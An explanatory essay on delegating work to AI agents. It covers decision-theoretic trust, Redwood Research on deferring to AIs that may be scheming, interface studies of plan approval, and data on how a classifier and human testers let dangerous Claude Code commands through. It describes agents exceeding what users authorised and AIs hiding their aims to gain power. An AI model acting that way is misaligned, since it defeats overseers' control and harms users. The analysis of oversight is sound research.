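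The agent may also choose an amount without checking what is in the cupboard. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to make an effort to find out the right decision. An agent that overspends by $200 and hasn't checked would favour $700, $200 more than the average right amount. Their solution forbids a range of amounts around $700 and raises the upper limit above $800. This makes guessing less attractive to the agent and gives it more freedom to use what it learns by checking. The solution assumes that the agent prefers to avoid effort, which may or may not be a good description of an AI system. The email agent that deletes every message older than thirty days without opening any of them at least behaves as if it were saving effort.

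### Total trust

The purchasing agent has perfect information but the wrong aim. The opposite case is an agent that shares its principal's aims exactly but may be mistaken about the facts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out when a principal should let such an agent decide for her.

They call the condition total trust. Take any quantity, such as the cost of replacing a lost document. Suppose the principal learns only that the expert's estimate of it is at least some figure t. If she totally trusts the expert, her own estimate will then be at least t too. This must hold for every quantity and every figure:

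her estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

Suppose the office manager thinks it is 50–50 whether accounts paid the March invoice. If they did, the agent is 90% confident that they did. If they didn't, it is 80% confident that they didn't. She totally trusts this agent, because if she learned that its confidence that the invoice was paid was above or below some level, hers would be too. Suppose also that deleting a paid invoice is worth 1 to her, deleting an unpaid one is worth −5, and keeping either is worth 0. On her own she would keep the invoice, since the expected value of deleting it is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. The agent would delete it only if accounts had paid it, so delegating is worth 0.5 to her.

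An agent that was 80% confident of the wrong answer each time would fail the test. If she learned that it thought the invoice was probably paid, she should conclude that the invoice was unpaid.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she is willing to let the expert choose in every possible decision. To see why she must trust the expert totally to delegate every decision, suppose she doesn't. Then for some quantity, she could learn that the expert's estimate is at least t and still have a clearly lower estimate herself. If the choice is between receiving that quantity and receiving a fixed sum just under t, the expert will take the quantity even though she expects to do better with the fixed sum, so there is at least one decision she shouldn't delegate.

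Total trust does not require her to adopt the expert's probabilities. The agent in the invoice example is too cautious, because whenever it is 90% confident that accounts have paid, they certainly have. She would correct its figure if she could see it, but she still does better by letting it decide than by deciding without it. She also doesn't have to trust an expert about everything. Dorst and colleagues point out that a person may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

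### Misalignment, accuracy and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) combine mistaken beliefs and different aims in one framework and apply it to AI. They ask how aligned a system has to be before it makes sense to delegate to it. Their answer depends on how closely the agent's objectives match the principal's (value alignment), how accurate its beliefs are (epistemic accuracy), and the range of problems and options open to it (reach). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

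The main theorem is about universal delegation, which means letting the agent make any decision at all. Universal delegation is rational only if the principal would agree with the agent's choices once she learned exactly which beliefs and objectives drive it. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. She may still know less than the agent before she learns this.

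The proof shows how any disagreement leads to a decision that she should not have delegated. Suppose that, knowing the agent's beliefs and objectives, she would prefer act A while it prefers act B. The proof constructs a choice in which A and B have different results only if the agent has those beliefs and objectives. The agent picks B, and she is worse off. The proof requires a set of available acts rich enough to contain such choices, and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and objectives.

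The purchasing agent fails this test no matter how little it overspends. An agent with b = 0.001, given a choice between the right amount and one dollar more, chooses the larger amount. Yet letting it restock the cupboard would cost the manager almost nothing. The theorem shows that an imperfectly aligned agent will do worse than its principal in at least one situation, but not how often this will happen or how large the loss will be.

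For delegation in a specific context, Herrmann and colleagues require much less. In one of their examples, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a single bet on it, at odds she doesn't yet know. The agent's probability of rain is either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain when its probability is 60% and impossible when it is 40%. She should let the agent decide, whatever the odds turn out to be, even though they would still disagree about some bets. If the bet costs 0.9 and pays 1 for rain, an agent at 60% turns it down, whereas she would take it if she knew the agent's probability. But she would also have turned it down without the agent, so she loses nothing by delegating.

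Reach matters because a more capable agent faces different decisions, as well as making better or worse ones. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals and follow the same rule for opening boxes with uncertain contents. Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach those three and two better ones. If each box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice gains about 0.67 per box on average and Bob gains 1.9. She should let Bob act for her, even if he charged a fee of 1 each time.

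Greater reach can also do harm, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. An email agent that can only archive messages never has to decide whether to forward a contract to a supplier. If it can also send mail, it faces that decision and may get it wrong. The principal therefore has to judge which new problems the agent will face because of its tools, as well as how it would handle the problems she has now.

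The framework's scoring method is open to question. Herrmann and colleagues score a decision-maker by subtracting its gains from its losses, and they count a missed gain as a loss. A cautious agent that turns down a good bet therefore scores worse than its average payoff would suggest. Bob does better on both measures in the box example, but the two could rank decision-makers differently in other cases, and a principal who cares only about results should use the average payoff.

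### What the Bayesian assumptions leave out

Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent are both Bayesian expected-utility maximisers. Each has definite probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to fixed preferences. They accept that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. AI systems built on neural networks may have circular preferences or behave differently in different contexts. If rewording a request changes what an agent does, there may be no fixed objective for the principal to learn.

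They argue that the assumptions make the problem easier, so if universal delegation is this demanding with transparent and rational agents, it can only be harder with opaque ones. This seems right for universal delegation, because an inconsistent agent has more ways to choose badly. This argument is less reassuring for context-specific delegation, where the principal needs to predict how the agent will behave in the cases she hands over. Good results on last month's mail are weaker evidence if small changes in wording can alter the agent's behaviour.

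The assumptions fit people poorly too. Someone who updated her beliefs as slowly as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment could follow the delegation rule perfectly and still delegate to the wrong agents.

The framework is also limited to a single decision to delegate, after which the principal does nothing. Herrmann and colleagues suggest extending it to sequences of decisions, and sketch a version in which she learns from the results of each one. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An office manager can find out whether her agent is careless by letting it handle newsletters, but testing it on legal documents may do too much damage.

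### Deferring to AI on almost everything

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses delegation on a much larger scale, with AI systems doing virtually all of the work of building their more capable successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people would trust the AI for everything and could not contain it if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Humans would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

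Redwood Research warns that deferring to AI systems in a hurry "poses huge risks" and says that buying more time for safety work would be much better. It also argues that avoiding deference becomes less practical as AI systems improve, and that deferring is probably the best strategy available in a rush with no way to buy time. If deference is unavoidable, it recommends choosing systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the work, because these are less likely to be scheming, which means hiding their real aims to gain power.

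The supply cupboard example shows why this reasoning is coherent. Suppose the right amount to spend could be anything up to $2,000 instead of $1,000. The manager's loss from deciding alone rises to 0.333, while the loss from free delegation to the agent with b = 0.35 stays at 0.123, so free delegation becomes the better choice. In the same way, if people become less able to make good decisions about AI unaided, deferring to an imperfect AI may become the lesser risk, even though that AI would be no safer than before.

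The theorem about universal delegation doesn't rule this plan out, because Redwood Research needs deference to go better than the alternatives overall, not in every conceivable decision. But the plan comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. The AI would handle an enormous variety of decisions, many of them unforeseen, and its own choices would help determine which ones came up next, so any difference between its aims and people's would have many chances to matter. The manager could protect herself from an agent with b = 0.35 by setting a spending limit, but full deference by definition gives up that kind of protection. Redwood Research also describes partial deference, in which people hand over some tasks and keep control of others, and expects it to be important well before full deference. Partial deference is much closer to the context-specific delegation that Herrmann and colleagues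 defend.

Redwood Research's approach to full deference relies on the hope that early AI delegates will improve later ones. The first systems would not have to be perfect. If they were aligned, wise and competent enough, they would build successors that are better in all three respects, and the process would sustain itself. The essay calls this a "Basin of Good Deference".

Suppose the purchasing agent has to design its own replacement. If it judges designs by its own standards, it will build another agent that overspends by b, because that is the amount it considers right. A more capable agent would only do this more exactly. For b to shrink, the agent must want its successor to serve the manager's aims rather than its own. So an agent that is somewhat misaligned about supplies can still start a process of improvement, but only if it is aligned about correcting misalignment. Redwood Research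 asks for this in the form of corrigibility, meaning that the AI should obey and be honest with a designated group of people, let them change its specification, and build successors that do the same. This is consistent with the theorem because it requires close alignment in one area and tolerates flaws in others, though every later successor depends on that one area.

Even a corrigible agent will make mistakes. Suppose each generation removes a fifth of the bias it inherited and accidentally adds 0.01. Starting from b = 0.35, the bias falls towards 0.05. At that level, the loss from delegating the supply budget is only 0.0025, but universal delegation would still not meet the theorem's condition. If each generation added 0.1 instead, the bias would rise towards 0.5. Whether there is a basin therefore depends on how quickly AI systems correct old errors relative to how quickly they introduce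 new ones. A real system's misalignment would not be a single number that anyone could track.

Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin is real but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. The essay proposes testing the AI's behaviour but concedes that the tests would differ massively from actual deference. It treats scheming as a separate problem, although it considers ruling out scheming most of the difficulty in reaching a high level of assurance. It also tentatively guesses that, after a good start and with perhaps a month's lead over other risks, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing those risks. Someone deciding whether to defer would have to multiply that figure by the chance that the start really was good. If she put that chance at one half, a 90% success rate afterwards would give her a 45% chance of a good start followed by success.

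## A daily assistant that shows its plan before acting

A principal who has decided to delegate can still ask to see the agent's plan, correct it, and then either let the agent run or check each step as it goes. This could narrow the epistemic gap, because she learns what the agent plans to do while she can still change it. But in an experiment with 248 people, taking part in the planning did not help them tell good plans from bad ones, and most of them trusted flawed plans that looked sensible. The hope that it would help rests on ideas about user control that researchers in human-computer interaction developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

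### Seeing and undoing one's own actions

When the office manager drags a message to the trash, she sees the message, moves it herself, watches it leave the inbox and can drag it back. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, named this style of interface direct manipulation. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) lists its three principles. The screen continuously shows the relevant objects and actions. The user points or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and the user can see its effect at once.

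These principles help a person trust her own actions because she can check the result of each step. If the wrong message disappears, she knows which movement caused it and can undo it before doing anything else. Shneiderman argues that users gain confidence because they start each action themselves and can predict the system's response, and that they are less anxious when they can easily reverse what they did.

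Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, explain the same advantage in terms of two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goals and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether they have reached their goal. Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the display shows only the current level. He has to read it several times and work out the rate in his head. Displaying the rate would narrow the gulf of evaluation.

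Hutchins and colleagues also distinguish interfaces that resemble a conversation about a hidden world from interfaces that are themselves a world in which the user acts. An email agent returns the office manager to the conversational kind. She can type "clear my old mail" without touching a menu, which seems to narrow the gulf of execution, but she still hasn't said what "old" means, so the agent has to decide what she would otherwise have worked out message by message. The gulf of evaluation gets wider because she learns of forty changes at once, from a report.

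### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, Shneiderman twice debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory in public about whether software should act on its users' behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out both positions. Maes defined a software agent as a program that is tailored to an individual user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change.

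Maes argued that direct manipulation suited a kind of computing that was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, every file on a computer was where its user had put it. The web, by contrast, changed constantly and had no structure that anyone could display on a screen, while computer users were becoming less expert and had more to keep track of. Overloaded people have to delegate, she said, and they would not want to do some tasks even with a perfect interface. She would not repair her own car, however easy the controls were. She did not know exactly how her mechanic would fix it, and did not mind as long as he did the job reasonably well and saved her time.

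Kasbah, one of her group's systems, shows how much control she had in mind. A user could tell an agent to sell a music CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. The user left the haggling to the agent but set the minimum price, like the office manager who sets a spending limit for her purchasing agent.

Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He wanted users to understand the display and predict what the system would do, so that they would accept responsibility for the result. He said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents made the computer seem responsible for failures that programmers or operators had caused. In his own paper, he also doubted that software could infer people's intentions from vague statements. He argued that even occasional surprises do harm, because users have to stop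 to find out what changed and may not know how to change it back. He noted that designers rarely let users monitor the agents.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" if what the user saw stayed predictable, as when a car's engine computer adjusts the fuel mixture but the ignition key works as usual.

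When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had worked on applications where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, did little harm. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Her case for delegation therefore doesn't necessarily apply to an agent that pays bills or deletes records. Shneiderman expected direct manipulation to influence advanced interfaces more than agents would, which looks doubtful now that agents write software and book travel. But his complaint that agent designers neglected supervision has become more relevant as agents have gained more power to act.

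### When a system should act unasked

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit.

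Horvitz proposed twelve principles for such systems. Several concern what a system should do when it may have misread the user. It should consider how unsure it is of her goals, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask her about important doubts if the answer is worth the interruption. She should be able to start and stop it easily, and its bad guesses should do little harm. When unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. The other principles cover timing, courtesy, offering a real advantage over doing the job by hand, letting the user refine the result, remembering recent exchanges and learning from what she does.

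The decision about whether to act can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Let G be what she gains if the system acts rightly, and L what she loses if it acts wrongly, both compared with its doing nothing. The expected value of acting is then pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

If L and G are equal, the system should act when p is above 0.5. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, p has to exceed 0.9. The threshold depends on the user's circumstances as well as the system's accuracy. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it.

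An undo function lowers the threshold by reducing the harm from mistakes. Suppose G is 1 and L is 9, but the user can reverse a wrong action with a loss of only 1. If she always notices the mistake in time, L falls to 1 and the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If she notices only half the time, the expected loss is 5 and the threshold is 0.83. An undo button therefore helps much less when the user may miss the mistake, and it doesn't help at all if the agent has sent money to someone who won't return it.

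Asking first is the third option. Suppose the interruption counts as a loss of 0.2 and the user always answers correctly. With G at 1 and L at 9, the system should do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and about 0.98, and act without asking only above that. Asking is best over most of the range because it removes the risk of a wrong action in exchange for a small loss, but this depends on the user answering correctly.

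### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an agent that shows them its plan. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than today's. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as a payment or a flight search.

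The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group let the assistant plan and act alone. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, but could not intervene once the assistant started acting. A third had to accept the plan but checked every action, and could approve it, give feedback or choose a different action by hand. The last group could both edit the plan and control each action.

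He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the assistant's original plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. After seeing the plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that the researchers had rated 5, the top rating, or distrusted one with a lower rating.

| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, across the four groups | Correct result, assistant alone | Correct result, user involved in both stages |
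|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

Involvement in planning did not make participants' trust better calibrated. On average, about half of the judgements were calibrated in every group. The alarm task was the only one with a significant difference, and people who could edit the plan did worse on it. Checking each action did not significantly improve the calibration of participants' trust in the results either. Their general trust in the assistant was much the same in all four groups. Involvement did make the work feel more demanding and participants less confident.

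In the currency task, participants often trusted a plan that looked plausible but was wrong. The participant wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant put both transactions in one step, but its software could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Every run with the original plan failed. Yet 80% to 89% of the participants who could not edit this plan said they trusted it, and about half still trusted the result after the assistant had finished. Of the participants who could split the step, only 10% to 13% ended up with both transactions. One participant in the study reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

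This flaw was hard to see because the plan seemed complete when read as ordinary English, even though it broke a software rule that a tutorial had taught participants. The plan looked like a description of what would happen, but the result also depended on how the software converted each step into an action.

The calibration figures for the other tasks should be read with more caution. In the credit card task, He and colleagues rated the original plan 3, but the assistant working alone produced the right result 78% of the time. A participant who expected a correct outcome was usually right, although the study counted her trust as misplaced. In the Japan trip task, the plan deserved its top rating, so trusting it counted as calibrated, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust because both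 the plan and the result were wrong.

Involving people had mixed effects on performance. The group involved in both stages got 56% of results right, compared with 54% for the assistant alone, and the difference was not significant. Editing helped a few people with the currency plan but made some good plans worse. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% with no involvement to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not check the actions. Checking each action helped more on the trip to Japan, raising success from 3–6% to 22–23%.

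The assistant also produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 runs that followed a top-rated plan. In nearly half of these, it picked the right action but gave it a wrong detail, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action. Someone who approves a plan has not checked the details that the agent will fill in later.

The earlier calculation favored asking because it assumed that the user would catch wrong actions, and these results cast doubt on that assumption. If G stays at 1, L at 9 and the penalty for an interruption at 0.2, but the user approves every correct action and catches only one wrong action in five, asking is never the best option. The system should do nothing when the probability that the action is correct is below 0.9, and act without asking when it is above 0.9. If the user catches four wrong actions in five, asking is best between about 0.71 and 0.97. The value of asking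 for approval therefore depends on how well the user can spot errors, and participants in this experiment were mostly poor at it, at least when judging plans.

Some features of the study limit how far it applies. No real money changed hands, and the bonus for each good plan or correct result was £0.05. Participants who noticed a missing step during execution could not go back and add it, which many real agents would allow. Current agents would avoid most of the errors that GPT-3.5-turbo made. The finding about people is more likely to last than the error rates, because a stronger model's flawed plans will probably look at least as convincing.

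### Later experiments on shared planning and pausing

A small study with a more capable system had broadly similar results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Users could edit its plan, take over the browser at any time and approve actions that the agent could not reverse. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, people and the agent together failed one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

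Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then asked 12 people to judge finished tasks using different summaries of the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Similarly, the currency plan's sensible outline hid a failure in carrying it out. The ranking of the summaries is tentative because the study had so few participants.

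The study also found that users often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result as they watched the agent work, so a plan approved in advance may not match what they later want. The office manager changed her mind in the same way when she was clearing her own inbox and realised halfway through that two messages belonged to a dispute. A plan she had approved at the start would not have accounted for the dispute.

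Pausing partway through gives the user a chance to make such corrections. Horvitz's formula covers a single action, but an agent's early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore studied when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. The participants typically read the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. A button for taking over didn't solve the problem, because six were unsure when to use it.

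A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has ten steps of one minute each, and each check also takes a minute. The user always notices a mistake, and the agent then repeats everything since the last successful check. The average time in minutes depends on how often each step goes wrong:

| When the user checks | 10% of steps go wrong | 1% of steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 22.2 | 20.2 |
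| After every two steps | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| After every five steps | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| Only at the end | 31.5 | 12.2 |

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model to choose the pauses and tested it with 48 people. Pausing during the task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The saving may be smaller with today's agents. They cite success rates of about 30% on tasks with ten steps, which is close to the first column of the example, where the agent gets all ten steps right 35% of the time. In the second column, checking only at the end is fastest. Better agents therefore weaken the case for pausing to save time, but there is still reason to pause before an irreversible action.

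This result is compatible with the earlier experiment because the two studies address different questions. Zhou and colleagues show that a well-timed pause can save work, and He and colleagues show that taking part doesn't necessarily improve a person's judgement of what she sees. Pauses can also take a lot of attention. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants who revised possibly faulty plans for teams of agents took 70 to 171 minutes to complete a tutorial, four tasks and two short surveys.

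Engineers have long ranked the ways of dividing work between people and machines as levels of automation. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) uses five levels for AI agents in supply chains and sets them through the agent's instructions. At the lowest level, the agent needs the user's approval to carry out anything it suggests. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and then an approver, and at the highest level the user only watches. Results from the daily assistant suggest that no single level suits every task, since user involvement helped with the trip to Japan but did harm with the alarm. Adjusting the level is difficult, though. At the fourth level, the agent may involve the user only in situations that are risky or were specified beforehand. Unless someone has listed the risky situations, the agent has to recognise them itself, and it won't ask about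 a danger it has missed.

### Which principles still apply

Reversibility carries over to agents best. It limits the damage from a misunderstanding, whatever the cause, and doesn't require the overseer to predict the agent's steps. Horvitz's advice to do less when unsure also holds. An email agent that moves doubtful invoices to a separate folder saves some work without making a decision its principal might regret. An easy way to stop the agent is still valuable too, but it helps only if someone is watching or the agent has paused to consult them.

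Visibility and immediate feedback need to change because the agent chooses its own steps. A display of every click would give the office manager more to read than the mail, while a simplified plan can leave out important details. She would learn more from a preview of the messages the agent plans to delete and the assumptions behind its choice, such as "older than thirty days". He and colleagues similarly suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of a plan, so that users can see what their edits would do. In the currency task, such a preview would have shown one transaction instead of the required two.

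Horvitz's threshold is also harder to apply to an agent that can invent new steps. LookOut had to estimate the probability that its user wanted one familiar service with roughly known consequences. An agent that invents a step has to estimate p, L and G for it, and the misunderstanding that led it to propose the step may also distort its estimate of p. If it has taken "clear" to mean "delete", it may be very confident that the user wants the messages deleted. The formula is still correct, but a designer needs evidence about L from outside the agent, such as a fixed list of actions that always require approval.

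An agent with real discretion cannot be predictable in Shneiderman's sense. If the office manager could foresee every action, she would already have made all the decisions herself, and the agent would only be carrying them out. She can still set predictable limits, as Kasbah's users did when they chose the lowest price an agent could accept. The link between control and responsibility is also weaker than Shneiderman hoped. Participants who were asked to approve the currency plan could have edited it to prevent the mistake, but most did not understand the plan well enough to see the mistake.

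## The coding agent that asks permission for each command

A person can approve or refuse each action just before the agent takes it, instead of approving a plan in advance. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic then handed most of these decisions to a second AI model. The company had found that users approved almost every request, and that most people in an experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

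### What a permission prompt shows

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A shell command is a text instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder or start a program. The developer can approve the action once or refuse it. Most prompts also let her attach a comment for the agent, and some let her tell Claude Code to stop asking about that kind of action, according to other Anthropic documentation.

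A developer can approve a command with less judgement than she would need to type it. When she types a command, she starts with an aim and looks for a command that serves it, but when a prompt shows her one, she has to work out what it is for, and she can click "approve" without doing so. This design relies on approval carrying the same judgement as typing. If it did, prompts would close much of the epistemic gap, because the agent could do only what the developer had in effect decided to do.

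She may also be able to read a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 31 of the 290 user reports the paper analyses, the prompt gave the user too little information. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the shallowest information anyone has to decide on.

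Even an expert can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent shows the same prompt, proposing "make clean && make" to remove old build files and compile the program again. In one project the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in the other a configuration file defines "clean" differently, and the command deletes the source code and its history. A developer who typed the command herself might not have read the configuration file either, but she would usually know the project and have a reason for running the command there.

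Sometimes a command is dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the permission prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

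### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Anthropic interprets these figures as a habit of clicking through prompts, which it attributes to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many of them.

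The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of commands. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 in 1,000, but she may refuse those because they are slow or unnecessary and still approve the dangerous one.

The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks. A developer who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a better draft. Developers can also push back on a plan without finding its flaw, as the currency task showed. The share of sessions with permission prompts turned off is clearer evidence, because those users have given up the chance to refuse most actions. Some of them, though, may work in an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage.

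### An automated reviewer

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions. Interactive terminal sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Riskier actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the fast one flags. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

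The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, because these may contain hostile instructions.

Like a human overseer, the classifier has to infer from a short request what the user meant to allow. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

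### One dangerous command

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

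The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
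| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would stop 89.0%, so adding a human reviewer to every session would raise the share stopped by about 0.6 percentage points.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but these people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. One possible reason is that some commands look harmless to anyone who sees only the text.

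The experiment also gives the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Claude Code. Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

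Fatigue can't be the main explanation, though, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might prevent the fall from 17% to 5% in the share they caught, but even 17% is far below the classifier's 89%.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had less to lose than developers at work, because the codebase was not theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the result describes the group and not how reliable any one person is. Anthropic was also testing its own product against an alternative it wanted to replace. It used commands it described as clearly dangerous, and auto mode might have done worse on subtler ones.

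People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues with 80 volunteers, those who saw conventional prompts refused 45% of unsafe requests.

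But participants in both studies knew that reviewing was their job, and more than a third of the requests in Yan's study and half of those in the other should have been refused. A developer sees dangerous commands much more rarely, while trying to get something else done. So the 13.6% is probably too low as a measure of what people can do, but it may be roughly right for people who answer prompts in the middle of other work. Anthropic's engineering article makes a similar distinction when it says that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

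Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The flagging could also distort the percentages. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, five of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the rate across all sessions is 0.5% in both modes.

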